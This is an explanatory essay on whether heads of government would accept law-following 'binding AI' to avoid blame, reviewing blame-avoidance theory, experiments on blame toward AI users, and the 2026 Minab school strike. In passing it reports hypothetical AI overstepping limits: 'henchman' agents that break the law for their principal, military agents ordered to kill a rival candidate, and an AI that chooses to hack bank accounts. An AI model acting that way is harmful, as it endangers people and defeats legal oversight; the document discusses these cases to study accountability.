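# Limits of blame avoidance as a motive for leaders to accept binding AI

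## What is the argument that leaders would accept binding AI to avoid blame?

Blame avoidance means choosing policies or arrangements to escape responsibility for unpopular outcomes. For example, a minister might let an independent board set electricity prices so that there is someone else to blame when bills go up. Political scientists have used the idea since the 1980s to explain why elected politicians sometimes give away power they would be expected to keep.

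Some people expect presidents and prime ministers to accept binding AI to avoid blame. Binding AI is an AI system that follows laws or the decisions of institutions, and that the leader using it cannot simply order to do otherwise. They reason that a leader is hard to blame for a decision he or she could not make. No one has yet observed a head of government under such a system, so the evidence comes by analogy, mostly from legislatures, independent agencies and automatic budget formulas.

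### Credit, blame and the voters behind them

An older theory of what politicians want gave credit the main role. David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) treated members of the US Congress as "single-minded seekers of re-election" and concluded that they would spend their time advertising themselves, taking positions and claiming credit (Bitzer 2021). Mayhew defined credit claiming as acting so as to make others believe that one is personally responsible for something desirable the government did. Because the responsibility must seem personal, a local member gets no credit for a bridge that would have been built anyway, unless the member can persuade people otherwise.

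Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians want above all to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and only secondarily to claim credit for popular ones. They do so because voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains, a tendency Weaver called negativity bias. A government that takes 100 dollars a month from one group and gives it to another of the same size therefore loses more support than it gains at the next election. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, distinguished this loss aversion from the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good, and used "negativity bias" only for the latter. The argument about AI requires only loss aversion.

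Weaver argued that avoiding blame comes first even for a politician with large ambitions, because one who fails to escape blame soon loses office and can pursue nothing else. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, extend the point to leaders who care about a reputation or a legacy, since blame can ruin those too. They also distinguish what a politician does before anything has gone wrong from the fight over responsibility afterwards. Accepting a binding AI would be a step taken beforehand. They add that politicians take such steps in response to the threat they perceive, whatever the actual danger. A government with wide support may push through an unpopular policy without trying to protect itself from blame. So a leader who feels safe has little use for a blame shield, meaning an arrangement that lets the leader say truthfully that someone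 or something else decided.

Weaver's most surprising claim is that fear of blame leads politicians to surrender discretion, the freedom to choose case by case instead of following a rule, even where it offers them important chances to claim credit. One example is indexing, the automatic adjustment of benefits for inflation. A legislature that votes on each pension increase can take credit each time. Once the law ties pensions to prices, increases happen without a vote, so legislators can't take credit for them, but they also don't have to vote for a smaller increase than pensioners wanted. Politicians would agree to this only if they feared blame more than they wanted credit.

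The pattern is famous, but how widely it holds is less settled. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of American asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s, describes politicians as moving between open credit claiming, concealed credit claiming and two degrees of blame avoidance as conditions change. Their choice depends largely on how hard it is for the public to find out what they are doing. *On credit and blame* (2017) describes both motives as often invoked and poorly understood.

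*Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) combined social media posts and newsletters by members of Congress with survey experiments. Respondents believed the members' claims of credit and responded well to them, but few such claims reach the public, so an ordinary legislator loses little by giving up credit. A head of government presumably has more to lose because their announcements lead the news, and the analogy from Congress to a presidency is weakest here.

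### An AI that acts and an AI that refuses

Binding can work in two ways. The system may carry out a rule by itself, or it may decline orders that break the rule.

The closest existing model for an AI that acts is what Weaver calls "government by autopilot". A law sets a trigger, such as a deficit in the pension system, and a formula. When the finances reach the trigger, benefits fall or contributions rise unless the legislature votes to stop the change. Several European countries have enacted such provisions to adjust pensions as people live longer. Weaver writes that the politicians behind them want the adjustment to happen, but with "clean hands", far enough in the future that voters will not punish them for it. An AI could take the place of the formula. It would read the pension accounts every quarter, apply the statute, work out which pensioners fall under which exemption, and change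 the payments. It would do this without an order from the minister, who would have no power to order it to stop.

The fullest proposal for an AI that refuses orders comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents, which they define as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, to be loyal to the person they work for, but only within the law. They think the case for this is strongest where agents exercise government power. They call the opposite design an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its principal and it seems unlikely to be caught.

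One scenario in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is set in 2032. A president who is losing a re-election race uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. Agents acting as henchmen would start carrying out the order, while law-following agents would refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them any official power.

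O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require binding AI, so their proposal does not depend on leaders liking it. They grant that, from the principal's perspective, every built-in legal constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals". The blame argument is in effect that leaders would accept these constraints willingly, because they would get protection from blame in return.

The two designs protect leaders differently. An AI that acts gives the leader an answer to people who lost something. The leader can tell angry pensioners that the statute and the system cut their payments, and that no one in the cabinet chose the date or the amount. This protection is weaker if politicians can turn the system off. Weaver reports that Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts in the run-up to elections. If everyone knows that a leader can stop the system, leaving it running looks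 like a decision. An AI that acts also makes it harder for the leader to claim credit when things go well, because the leader didn't make the decision.

An AI that refuses unlawful orders leaves the leader in charge of everything lawful. The leader still picks the policy, gives the order and gets whatever praise or anger follows. The AI's refusal can protect the leader from blame only for what the government did not do. If a leader's own supporters demand mass arrests without warrants, for example, the leader can reply that the system will not carry them out, and may be glad to say so. A refusal does not protect a leader who wanted the forbidden action, and may incriminate them. If the agents in the 2032 scenario kept a record, their refusal would be evidence that the president gave the order.

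Both designs protect a leader only if the binding is real. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that designers can build legal compliance into AI systems durably. If a leader's staff could retrain the system or persuade it to change its decision, the leader's claim to have had no choice would be false, and an opponent could show it. Presidential authority could also weaken the binding in the United States, where the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a duty to use law-following AI would intrude on that authority. An AI that had to accept the president's reading of the law would be much less binding than it looked. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still present law-following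 AI as a proposal, calling it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Bad outcomes cost leaders more than good outcomes earn them.
2. Delegating a decision moves the blame for it to the delegate.
3. An AI can be the delegate.
4. Therefore leaders will accept an AI that binds them.

Weaver's claim that politicians lose more from blame than they gain from credit describes how voters judge politicians in general. Whether it holds for a head of government depends on how much credit that leader can gain by deciding personally, especially when the country is in danger. The section "What credit does a leader lose when the AI decides?" covers how much of that credit an AI would take away.

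The idea that delegation shifts blame is an old one in the study of legislatures. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) gave an early account, which he called exploratory, of why legislators leave regulation to administrators. Central banks are the standard example of delegation. Hinterleitner and Sager give another example, in which officials who must decide on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals often rely on expert commissions to back them up, though the officials keep the political responsibility. Hinterleitner and Sager also point out that a politician needs formal authority to delegate a task, that colleagues may resist, and that "not every task can be delegated away".

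The legal scholar David Schoenbrod thinks politicians give up very little when they delegate. In LegBranch's *An interview with David Schoenbrod*, he complains that Congress writes statutes that let it take credit for the promised benefits, while agencies take the blame for the burdens and for failing to deliver the benefits. If leaders could arrange the same with an AI, they would get a much better deal than the one Weaver describes, in which politicians give up credit along with blame.

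Weaver's later evidence suggests another limit, which is that politicians gave up control most readily where they roughly agreed on the goal and wanted to avoid blame for an unpopular cut. Commissions that chose which military bases to close worked well, helped by a procedure that made Congress accept or reject each list whole. But failed commissions far outnumber successful ones, and Congress has been unwilling to grant commissions such a procedure on matters such as tax, where members care deeply and disagree. The section "Do leaders turn against rules and bodies that once shielded them?" covers what happens to such arrangements over time.

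Whether a machine can stand in for the commission is partly an experimental question, and "Does handing a decision to AI reduce the blame on the person in charge?" covers the experiments. O'Keefe and colleagues quote earlier work by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan on how people who hand dubious tasks to a delegate can deflect blame onto it, but they do so when discussing henchmen. An AI that does whatever the leader wants and hides the details may also provide deniability, without blocking anything the leader wants to do.

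The argument has a gap, because its premises show at most that a leader would like an AI to blame, not that the leader would want one that can refuse. To close the gap, binding has to give the leader extra protection from blame. It would most likely do this by making the leader's excuse true, since a leader who could have ordered otherwise is exposed once an inquiry finds the order, while one who could not is safe. The value of that protection must depend on what the AI might block. "What changes when the leader's hold on office is at stake?" and "What happened when an AI's limits blocked a government's aims?" cover cases where it blocks a great deal. "Would a right to override keep leaders willing to be bound?" covers whether leaders would accept binding AI if they had an override, a lawful but burdensome way to set its decision aside.

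### The bargain as an inequality

None of these works quantifies the bargain. The inequality below is an original illustration with invented figures.

Let q be the chance of a bad outcome, B the cost to the leader of taking the full blame for it, and C the value of taking the full credit for a good one. Deciding alone, the leader can expect (1−q)·C − q·B. With a binding AI the leader escapes a share s of the blame, forgoes a share c of the credit, and runs a risk r that the AI will block something vital, at a loss of V. The expected result becomes (1−q)·(1−c)·C − q·(1−s)·B − r·V. Subtract one from the other, and the leader does better with the AI when

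q·s·B > (1−q)·c·C + r·V.

The left side is the blame the leader expects to escape, and the right side is the credit and control the leader would lose. The gap between B and C represents negativity bias.

| | Routine benefit cuts | A war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad outcome (q) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of blame removed (s) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost of full blame (B) | 10 | 50 |
| Share of credit lost (c) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
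| Value of full credit (C) | 4 | 30 |
| Chance the AI blocks something vital (r) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Loss if it does (V) | 10 | 100 |
| Blame escaped | 3.0 | 4 |
| Price paid | 1.3 | 19 |
| Leader's choice | accept | refuse |

For the benefit cuts, accepting leaves the leader much better off, and the leader would still accept if the AI removed only a little over a fifth of the blame. For the war, the leader refuses by a wide margin. Even if the AI removed all the blame (s = 1), the comparison would be only 20 against 19.

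The leader refuses in the war case because the quantities grow by different amounts, not just because the stakes are higher. If B, C and V in the benefits case are all multiplied by five, both sides grow in proportion, to 15 against 6.5, and the leader still accepts. In the war case, blame is five times as damaging, but credit is worth seven and a half times as much and the loss from a blocked decision is ten times as large. The AI also shields the leader from less of the blame. If voters would blame an AI for a lost war as readily as for a late pension payment, s returns to 0.5, but the leader still refuses, by 10 against 19.

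Schoenbrod's view amounts to setting c at zero. In the war, that reduces the leader's loss to 10, which is still more than the gain of 4. Removing all risk of a vital refusal through an override would, by itself, reduce the loss to 9. But the override would probably also lower s, since voters can ask a leader who has one why they didn't use it.

Suppose an unbound AI, like the obedient henchman, takes as much credit away from the leader as a binding AI does but never blocks anything. The leader then prefers the binding AI only if it removes a large enough extra share of the blame to offset r·V. On the same figures, that extra share must be about 8 percentage points for the benefit cuts and more than 50 for the war.

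## Does handing a decision to AI reduce the blame on the person in charge?

In the bargain set out above, everything the leader gains depends on s, the share of the blame that the AI removes. The values of s used there were invented, but experiments on people give some idea of its actual size. Most found that the person in charge got as much blame as before, or slightly more, though one laboratory study found that they got less.

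### Experiments with machines

The best evidence that machines can shield people from blame is *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022). In a laboratory at a German university, 149 people each worked on ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The experimenters drew one answer at random, and if it was right, a third person earned extra money. That third person could raise or cut the participant's pay by up to 4 euros, and chose an amount in advance for each combination of choice and outcome.

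When the answer was wrong, third parties gave an average of 8.53 units to people who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to people who had delegated to the algorithm. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human brought no such benefit, with corresponding averages of 7.29 and 8.26.

The study compared delegators with non-delegators within each group, and did not directly test whether delegating to a machine protected people better than delegating to a human. Third parties also gave slightly more to people who succeeded with the algorithm (27.00 units) than to those who succeeded by themselves (23.78), though that gap could be due to chance. Compared with success, failure reduced pay by almost the same amount whether people did the work themselves (15.25 units) or used the algorithm (14.04). Participants may simply have approved of using an algorithm,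 whatever the result. The analogy to a head of government is also distant, since the deciders were anonymous, held no office and had less than half a euro at stake.

Results look different when the decision-maker is a public official. In a survey experiment on two samples of 923 and 1,842 Americans, respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from a risk algorithm, a probation officer or both. The judge who followed the algorithm got about 9% more blame than the judge who decided alone, although the researchers had predicted that following it would reduce the blame. The judge who went against the algorithm got about 6% more. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

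These effects are small and made no difference to whether respondents would vote for the judge. In a second study, with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but too weak to distinguish from zero. The most cautious interpretation is that the algorithm's advice had no effect, which is still evidence against the idea that it shields the judge from blame.

The second study also suggests why. Respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied on his or her own judgement, and people who thought so assigned more blame. One comment about judges was that "they hold the office". This sense of abdication accounts for about two thirds of the extra blame, although the researchers warn that this part of the analysis is fragile. When the judge defied the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33%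 more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge followed it, they assigned about 17% less, though this weaker pattern may be due to chance. Leaders whose voters respect experts might therefore avoid some blame by following an AI, but those who won office by attacking experts would probably avoid very little.

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, studied public organisations instead of individual officials. Their experiment, with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, compared discrimination by humans with discrimination by an algorithm. Respondents held the organisation no less responsible when the algorithm discriminated than when a human did. They held it more responsible for an algorithm developed in-house than for one developed externally, so a government that wants to avoid blame might do better to buy its AI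 than build it.

Working with an AI can lead people to put more blame on the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Respondents read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second employee. Nothing in the story showed which of the two had made the mistake. Respondents divided responsibility between them on a 100-point scale, and they gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI. The effect held even when respondents imagined themselves as the human, and it was about as large for a minor filing error as for falsified accounts.

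Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to respondents' belief that the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague would have. That belief accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. They did not preregister the experiments. They also compared an AI partner with a human partner, so their results do not show whether an employee working alone would have received more or less blame.

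### Ordinary delegation

Delegating to people might shift blame away from leaders better than delegating to machines does. In 2016, James, Jilke and colleagues tested delegation to people in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*. They showed 1,000 people in England photographs of dangerously broken streets in an imaginary town. They told a quarter of them that local politicians managed the repairs from day to day, a quarter that a unit inside the local government did, and a quarter that a private firm did. They didn't tell the rest who managed the repairs.

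Politicians received an average blame score of 80.6 out of 100 when they managed the work themselves, 76.4 when an internal unit managed it, and 77.9 when a private firm did. The drop for the private firm was too small to be reliable. People who were told nothing about the arrangements gave an average score of 75.4, so delegation only removed the extra blame that politicians attract by managing the work themselves.

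The internal unit removed about a twentieth of the blame. That would make s 0.05 in the bargain above, but a leader needs a little over 0.2 to accept binding AI even for routine benefit cuts. The comparison is rough because a survey rating isn't the same as lost votes, and because the study was about local politicians and potholes.

*A cross‐cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, in its original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private firm reduced the blame on politicians, though the shifts were typically weaker in East Asia. Public opinion of the delegate may explain why the results differ. James and colleagues suspected that their participants blamed politicians for choosing a private firm, and pointed to a survey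 in which 40% of people worried about private companies in public services. If the same applies to AI, how much blame a leader avoided would depend on how much voters trusted the technology before anything went wrong.

### Why the results differ

Differences in who was in control seem to explain much of the disagreement. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied this in a story about an AI that hacks into bank accounts for its user. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, the ratings were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI. In a third version, the AI chose the goal as well, and the user's rating was almost the same, at 49.4.

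The fall from 86.7 to 49.7 is far larger than any in the studies of officials. Part of it is unrelated to delegation, because ordering a theft is worse than asking for money. Participants still gave the user about 50 points of blame for a goal the user never set. In a further experiment, adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the causal responsibility that participants assigned to the user, but not what they assigned to the AI. A leader may therefore avoid more blame by pointing to the company that built the system, or the legislature that required it, than by pointing to the AI itself.

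| Study | Who is judged | What the machine does | Compared with | Blame on the human side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Participant in a laboratory | Replaces the participant's answers | Own work | Lower |
| Experiment on the judge | Judge | Advises | Deciding alone | Same or slightly higher |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Public organisation | Discriminates against citizens | A human who discriminates | Not lower |
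| Nyilasy and colleagues | Bank employee | Shares the work | A human partner | Higher |
| Carro and Lagnado | Private user | Chooses how to reach the goal | An AI that follows orders | Lower |

People blamed a private person less when a machine made the decision instead. Blame did not fall when the machine only advised or shared the work, or when the one being judged was a judge or a public body. Either the machine's role or the status of the one being judged could explain this difference, and no experiment has separated the two by changing one at a time. They lead to opposite predictions for a leader who accepts binding AI, because the AI would make the decision, which should reduce blame, but the leader would still hold office, which should keep blame in place. The Dutch result suggests that holding office may matter more, since the public body in that study was blamed no less when it delegated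 to an algorithm.

No study has tested an AI that the official could not overrule. The judge was free to ignore the algorithm, and participants in the German laboratory were free to keep their own answers. If blame follows control, a leader bound by law should get less blame than the judge or the participants did. But the leader who signs that law could face the same complaint as the judge, that they gave away a job voters elected someone to do. A successor who inherited the system would be harder to blame for it. Binding AI would therefore protect the leader who has to accept it less than it protects later leaders, which weakens blame avoidance as a motive for accepting it.

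The experiments also don't test refusals. In all of them, the harm comes from something a person or a machine did, never from a machine declining an order. Suppose an AI refuses to let the police hold a suspect without charge, and the suspect then plants a bomb. Nobody has measured whether voters would blame the AI, the legislature that wrote the rule, or the leader who accepted it.

Even when people blame an AI, they may later shift that blame to a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among an AI, the company that deployed it, its user and the victim in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. Of these jurors, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be legally at fault, and they had to divide the fault again among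 the other three. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, they moved blame from it to the user or the victim. These were private disputes, so the analogy to politics is loose, but voters have a similar problem. They cannot vote an AI out, so they can only punish its decision at an election by voting against a person or a party.

### Presidents

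A head of government may be harder to shield from blame than a judge or a town councillor. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politicized Presidency* (1985) that Americans hold the president responsible for almost everything the government does, whether or not the president can affect it. News coverage encourages this by treating presidents as the cause of economic results they barely influence. In Moe's account, presidents respond by seeking power to match their responsibility, putting loyal people in charge of agencies and moving decisions into the White House. If Moe is right, s is close to zero for a president. Fear of blame would then make presidents want more control, the opposite of what the argument for binding AI predicts.

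Other evidence suggests that giving up control can reduce blame. *Institutional Design and the Attribution of Presidential Control* (Ruder 2014) compared news coverage of two American agencies that enforce the same policy, only one of them under close presidential control. Coverage of that agency contained more political content tying it to the president, and in an experiment, this content led readers to attribute more control to the president. In *Agency Design, the Mass Media, and the Blame for Agency Scandals* (Ruder 2015), people who read a news report about a major agency scandal held the president more responsible if their version described the president's formal powers over the agency.

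Ruder's evidence is the closest to binding AI in one respect, because a president cannot simply give orders to an independent agency. It suggests that real limits on a president's power can reduce blame. But the effect depends on what people read, and Ruder also found, in a study of more than 150,000 newspaper articles, that many agencies with significant powers get very little attention. Voters who have never heard that a decision was out of the president's hands will probably assume the president made it.

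A leader who wanted a binding AI to deflect blame would therefore have to keep reminding voters of his or her own lack of power. That would be an odd message for most presidents, and they would also lose credit, as "What credit does a leader lose when the AI decides?" discusses. Moe and Ruder can both be right, because independence may protect a president from one agency's scandal while voters still hold the president responsible for a recession or a lost war.

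### The Minab school strike

A 2026 dispute over wartime blame involved a real AI system. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. The school was in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base, and its building had once been part of the base.

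In the war on Iran, the American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest and rank targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets. Maven was not a binding AI. Under American doctrine, military commanders decide whether to strike a target, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

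Critics blamed AI within days of the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In mid-March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed the human analysts who compile target lists and who had missed changes visible in satellite images. The New York Times (2026) found that the inquiry had yet to establish why the military used outdated information and who had failed to verify it. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets did not know. A former Pentagon official blamed the Trump administration for cutting the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths.

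In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of those reports, adds that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

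None of this is an official finding. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's conclusions in July. Three people familiar with the matter told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that military leaders had delayed ordering a standard intelligence review for months. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, when retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the role of AI as unresolved.

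So AI attracted some of the blame, but this probably didn't help anyone in charge. "Over-reliance on AI" is a charge against the people who relied on it, much like the complaint against the judge who followed the algorithm. The country's leaders also didn't need the software as an excuse. President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Leaders don't have to give up control to deny or delay, so a leader who can use these tactics has less reason to accept a binding AI as protection from blame.

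A binding AI might not have prevented the strike either. If its data still showed the building as part of the base, a rule against attacking schools would not have applied. People would again have argued about who failed to update the data.

### What if leaders only have to believe in the shield?

Defenders of the argument can reply that a leader who wrongly expected an AI to take the blame would still have a motive to accept it. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that politicians respond to the threat they perceive, and politicians may also be mistaken about how well an AI would protect them.

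*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, offers some support for this. Judges there already had access to a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The score ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from anyone below the high-risk group. The score was still calculated the same way, so a judge who had been using it only as information had no new reason to be lenient.

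Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it, before and after the change. The new policy also required judges to consider the score, which some had been ignoring, so Albright had to separate the effect of that requirement from the effect of the recommendation. The recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the line. The proposed explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad release from the judge to whoever designed the recommendation.

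Albright did not measure blame, so that explanation is inferred from how the judges behaved. The judges might also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted from them. If the blame explanation is right, the Kentucky judges expected a protection from blame that the American survey respondents did not give the judge in the drunk-driving case.

Feier and colleagues concluded that participants in their German laboratory experiment had not anticipated being judged more leniently if they delegated to a machine. When the delegate was a machine, 56% of participants delegated, compared with 46% when it was a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who delegated were mostly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

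If leaders wrongly believed that handing decisions to AI would reduce their blame, experience could also correct them. A bail judge might go years without a release that makes the news, so the same belief could go untested. But a head of government has constant polling and would find out after the first serious failure whether voters had accepted the AI as an excuse, and other leaders would see the result too.

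The Kentucky judges also didn't have to give up any power for whatever protection they thought they had, since they could still set bail as they liked. If advice is enough to make a decision-maker feel safe, a leader can feel just as safe with an AI that only recommends. The Kentucky evidence is therefore a better reason to expect leaders to want AI advisers than to expect them to accept an AI that can refuse their orders.

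## What credit does a leader lose when the AI decides?

A leader who convinces voters that an AI sets electricity prices has an excuse when prices rise, but will struggle to take credit when they fall. Voters give both blame and credit to whoever they see as the cause, so a leader who avoids blame by convincing them that he or she was not the cause also gives up the credit.

Carro and Lagnado found something similar in another version of their story about hacked bank accounts. Either the human or the AI asked for money, and the other chose to get it by hacking. Participants assigned more causal responsibility and blame to whichever did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado didn't measure credit, because the story is about a crime. If credit works the same way, an AI that acts will get the credit for whatever it carries out, while an AI that refuses will deprive the leader only of the credit for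 popular things that the law forbids.

If an AI removed equal shares of credit and blame, many leaders would benefit, because blame usually hurts them more than credit helps. But most of the research on AI suggests that people who use it lose more credit than blame.

### The credit-blame asymmetry

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argued that people can deserve blame for a harm just by being careless, but deserve credit for a benefit only if they put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. Generative AI reduces the effort and talent that a good result takes, which makes credit harder to earn but doesn't change the standard for blame. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to produce "achievement gaps", useful results that no human can claim as an achievement. By the same reasoning, a minister who lets an AI award housing grants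 has done nothing impressive if the money reaches the right families, but looks negligent if it goes to the wrong ones.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of public opinion among 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Respondents read about Robin, who produced a blog post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing, then skimmed the post and published it. The post either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation, and respondents rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

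The table shows how those ratings changed compared with writing the post without AI. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled its comparison.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personal model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

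The standard model significantly reduced Robin's credit in all three countries. Neither model significantly reduced Robin's blame in any country, and both increased it in the United Kingdom. With the personal model, Robin got about as much credit as for writing without AI, perhaps because the model drew on Robin's past work. A binding AI is more like the standard model, since it follows laws and institutions instead of the leader's habits and preferences.

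Losing credit can also cost people money. In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 experiments with 3,846 people. In one, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average, but $33 if the designer had asked to use AI. The effect also appeared with real gig workers and real payments. Permanent staff lost as much as freelancers, and a designer who had worked with the employer for four years lost as much as a new one.

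Participants paid AI users less because they thought those workers deserved less credit. The reduction was smaller where an employment contract made it harder to cut pay. A leader has no such contract with voters, who can withdraw their support for any reason. The 30% cut in a designer's fee is smaller than the loss of half the credit assumed in the first section's inequality, though fees are a poor measure of votes.

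In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked other workers' profiles, which showed how accurate each person had been and how much they had relied on AI. They earned more if the people they ranked highly went on to do well. They still marked people down for relying on AI, so a person who used it less could outrank someone whose accuracy was 10 percentage points higher. Workers also used AI less when they knew a manager would see how much they used it. A leader who wants to use AI to avoid blame can't escape this penalty by hiding the AI, because voters can't blame an AI they don't know about.

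In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants held the driver less responsible, both for crashing and for avoiding a crash, when the assistant was working than when it was inactive. On a 200-point scale, the reduction was 28 points for crashing and 43 points for avoiding a crash, though the difference between the two may be due to chance.

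The assistant's ratings differed much more. Being active raised its responsibility rating by 47 points after a crash and by 137 points when there was no crash. Respondents held it about as responsible as the driver for avoiding the crash, even though it had only given a warning. In a follow-up with 194 people, a warning system without AI did not reduce the driver's responsibility rating. So a leader may lose some credit even to an AI that only gives advice and doesn't block any decisions.

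### From workers to leaders

Most of these subjects are workers, drivers or writers, so the results apply only partly to leaders. Employers pay for skill and effort, and using AI may suggest less of both. Voters may care mainly about whether prices fell. Moe's account suggests that presidents get credit for economic booms they did little to cause, so they might also get credit for an AI's good decisions.

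The AI would not compete for the praise either. *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Battle for Credit* presents a mathematical model of a politician who wants to claim every success and blame officials for every failure. The politician holds back partly to protect her reputation, and partly because blame and credit affect how hard officials work afterwards. An AI doesn't work less hard when a politician blames it, so a leader would have one less reason to hold back.

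Attitudes to AI may also change. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) did not find a penalty for disclosing AI use among software professionals, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. But the disclosure in that study named a human as the author and AI as a tool, whereas a leader who wants protection from blame has to say that the AI made the decision.

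Research on private contracting is a closer match for leaders, because people are judging a government. In a survey experiment, *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government* found that people were less likely to connect a service with the government when a private firm delivered it. They then rated the government's performance lower and felt less represented by it. They also blamed local government for a firm's failures more than they praised it for a firm's successes, the same asymmetry as in the AI studies. But a council chooses its contractor and can replace it, so voters have more reason to blame a council for a bad firm than a leader for a binding AI.

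*Hybrid Governance and the Attribution of Political Responsibility* reports contrary evidence from an experiment with more than 1,000 Americans. Once participants knew how well an infrastructure project had performed, their voting intentions no longer depended on who had delivered it. If voters treat AI in the same way, a leader keeps all the credit for its good decisions and all the blame for its bad ones. Avoiding blame would then be no reason to accept binding AI.

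### What voters think of politicians who let AI decide

Some voters may object to a politician handing decisions to AI even before they see any results. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm*, asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan to rate their support for two uses of AI in politics from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Support for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. Support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" averaged 2.21 in Japan and 1.40 in the UK, where nearly four in five respondents gave it the lowest score.

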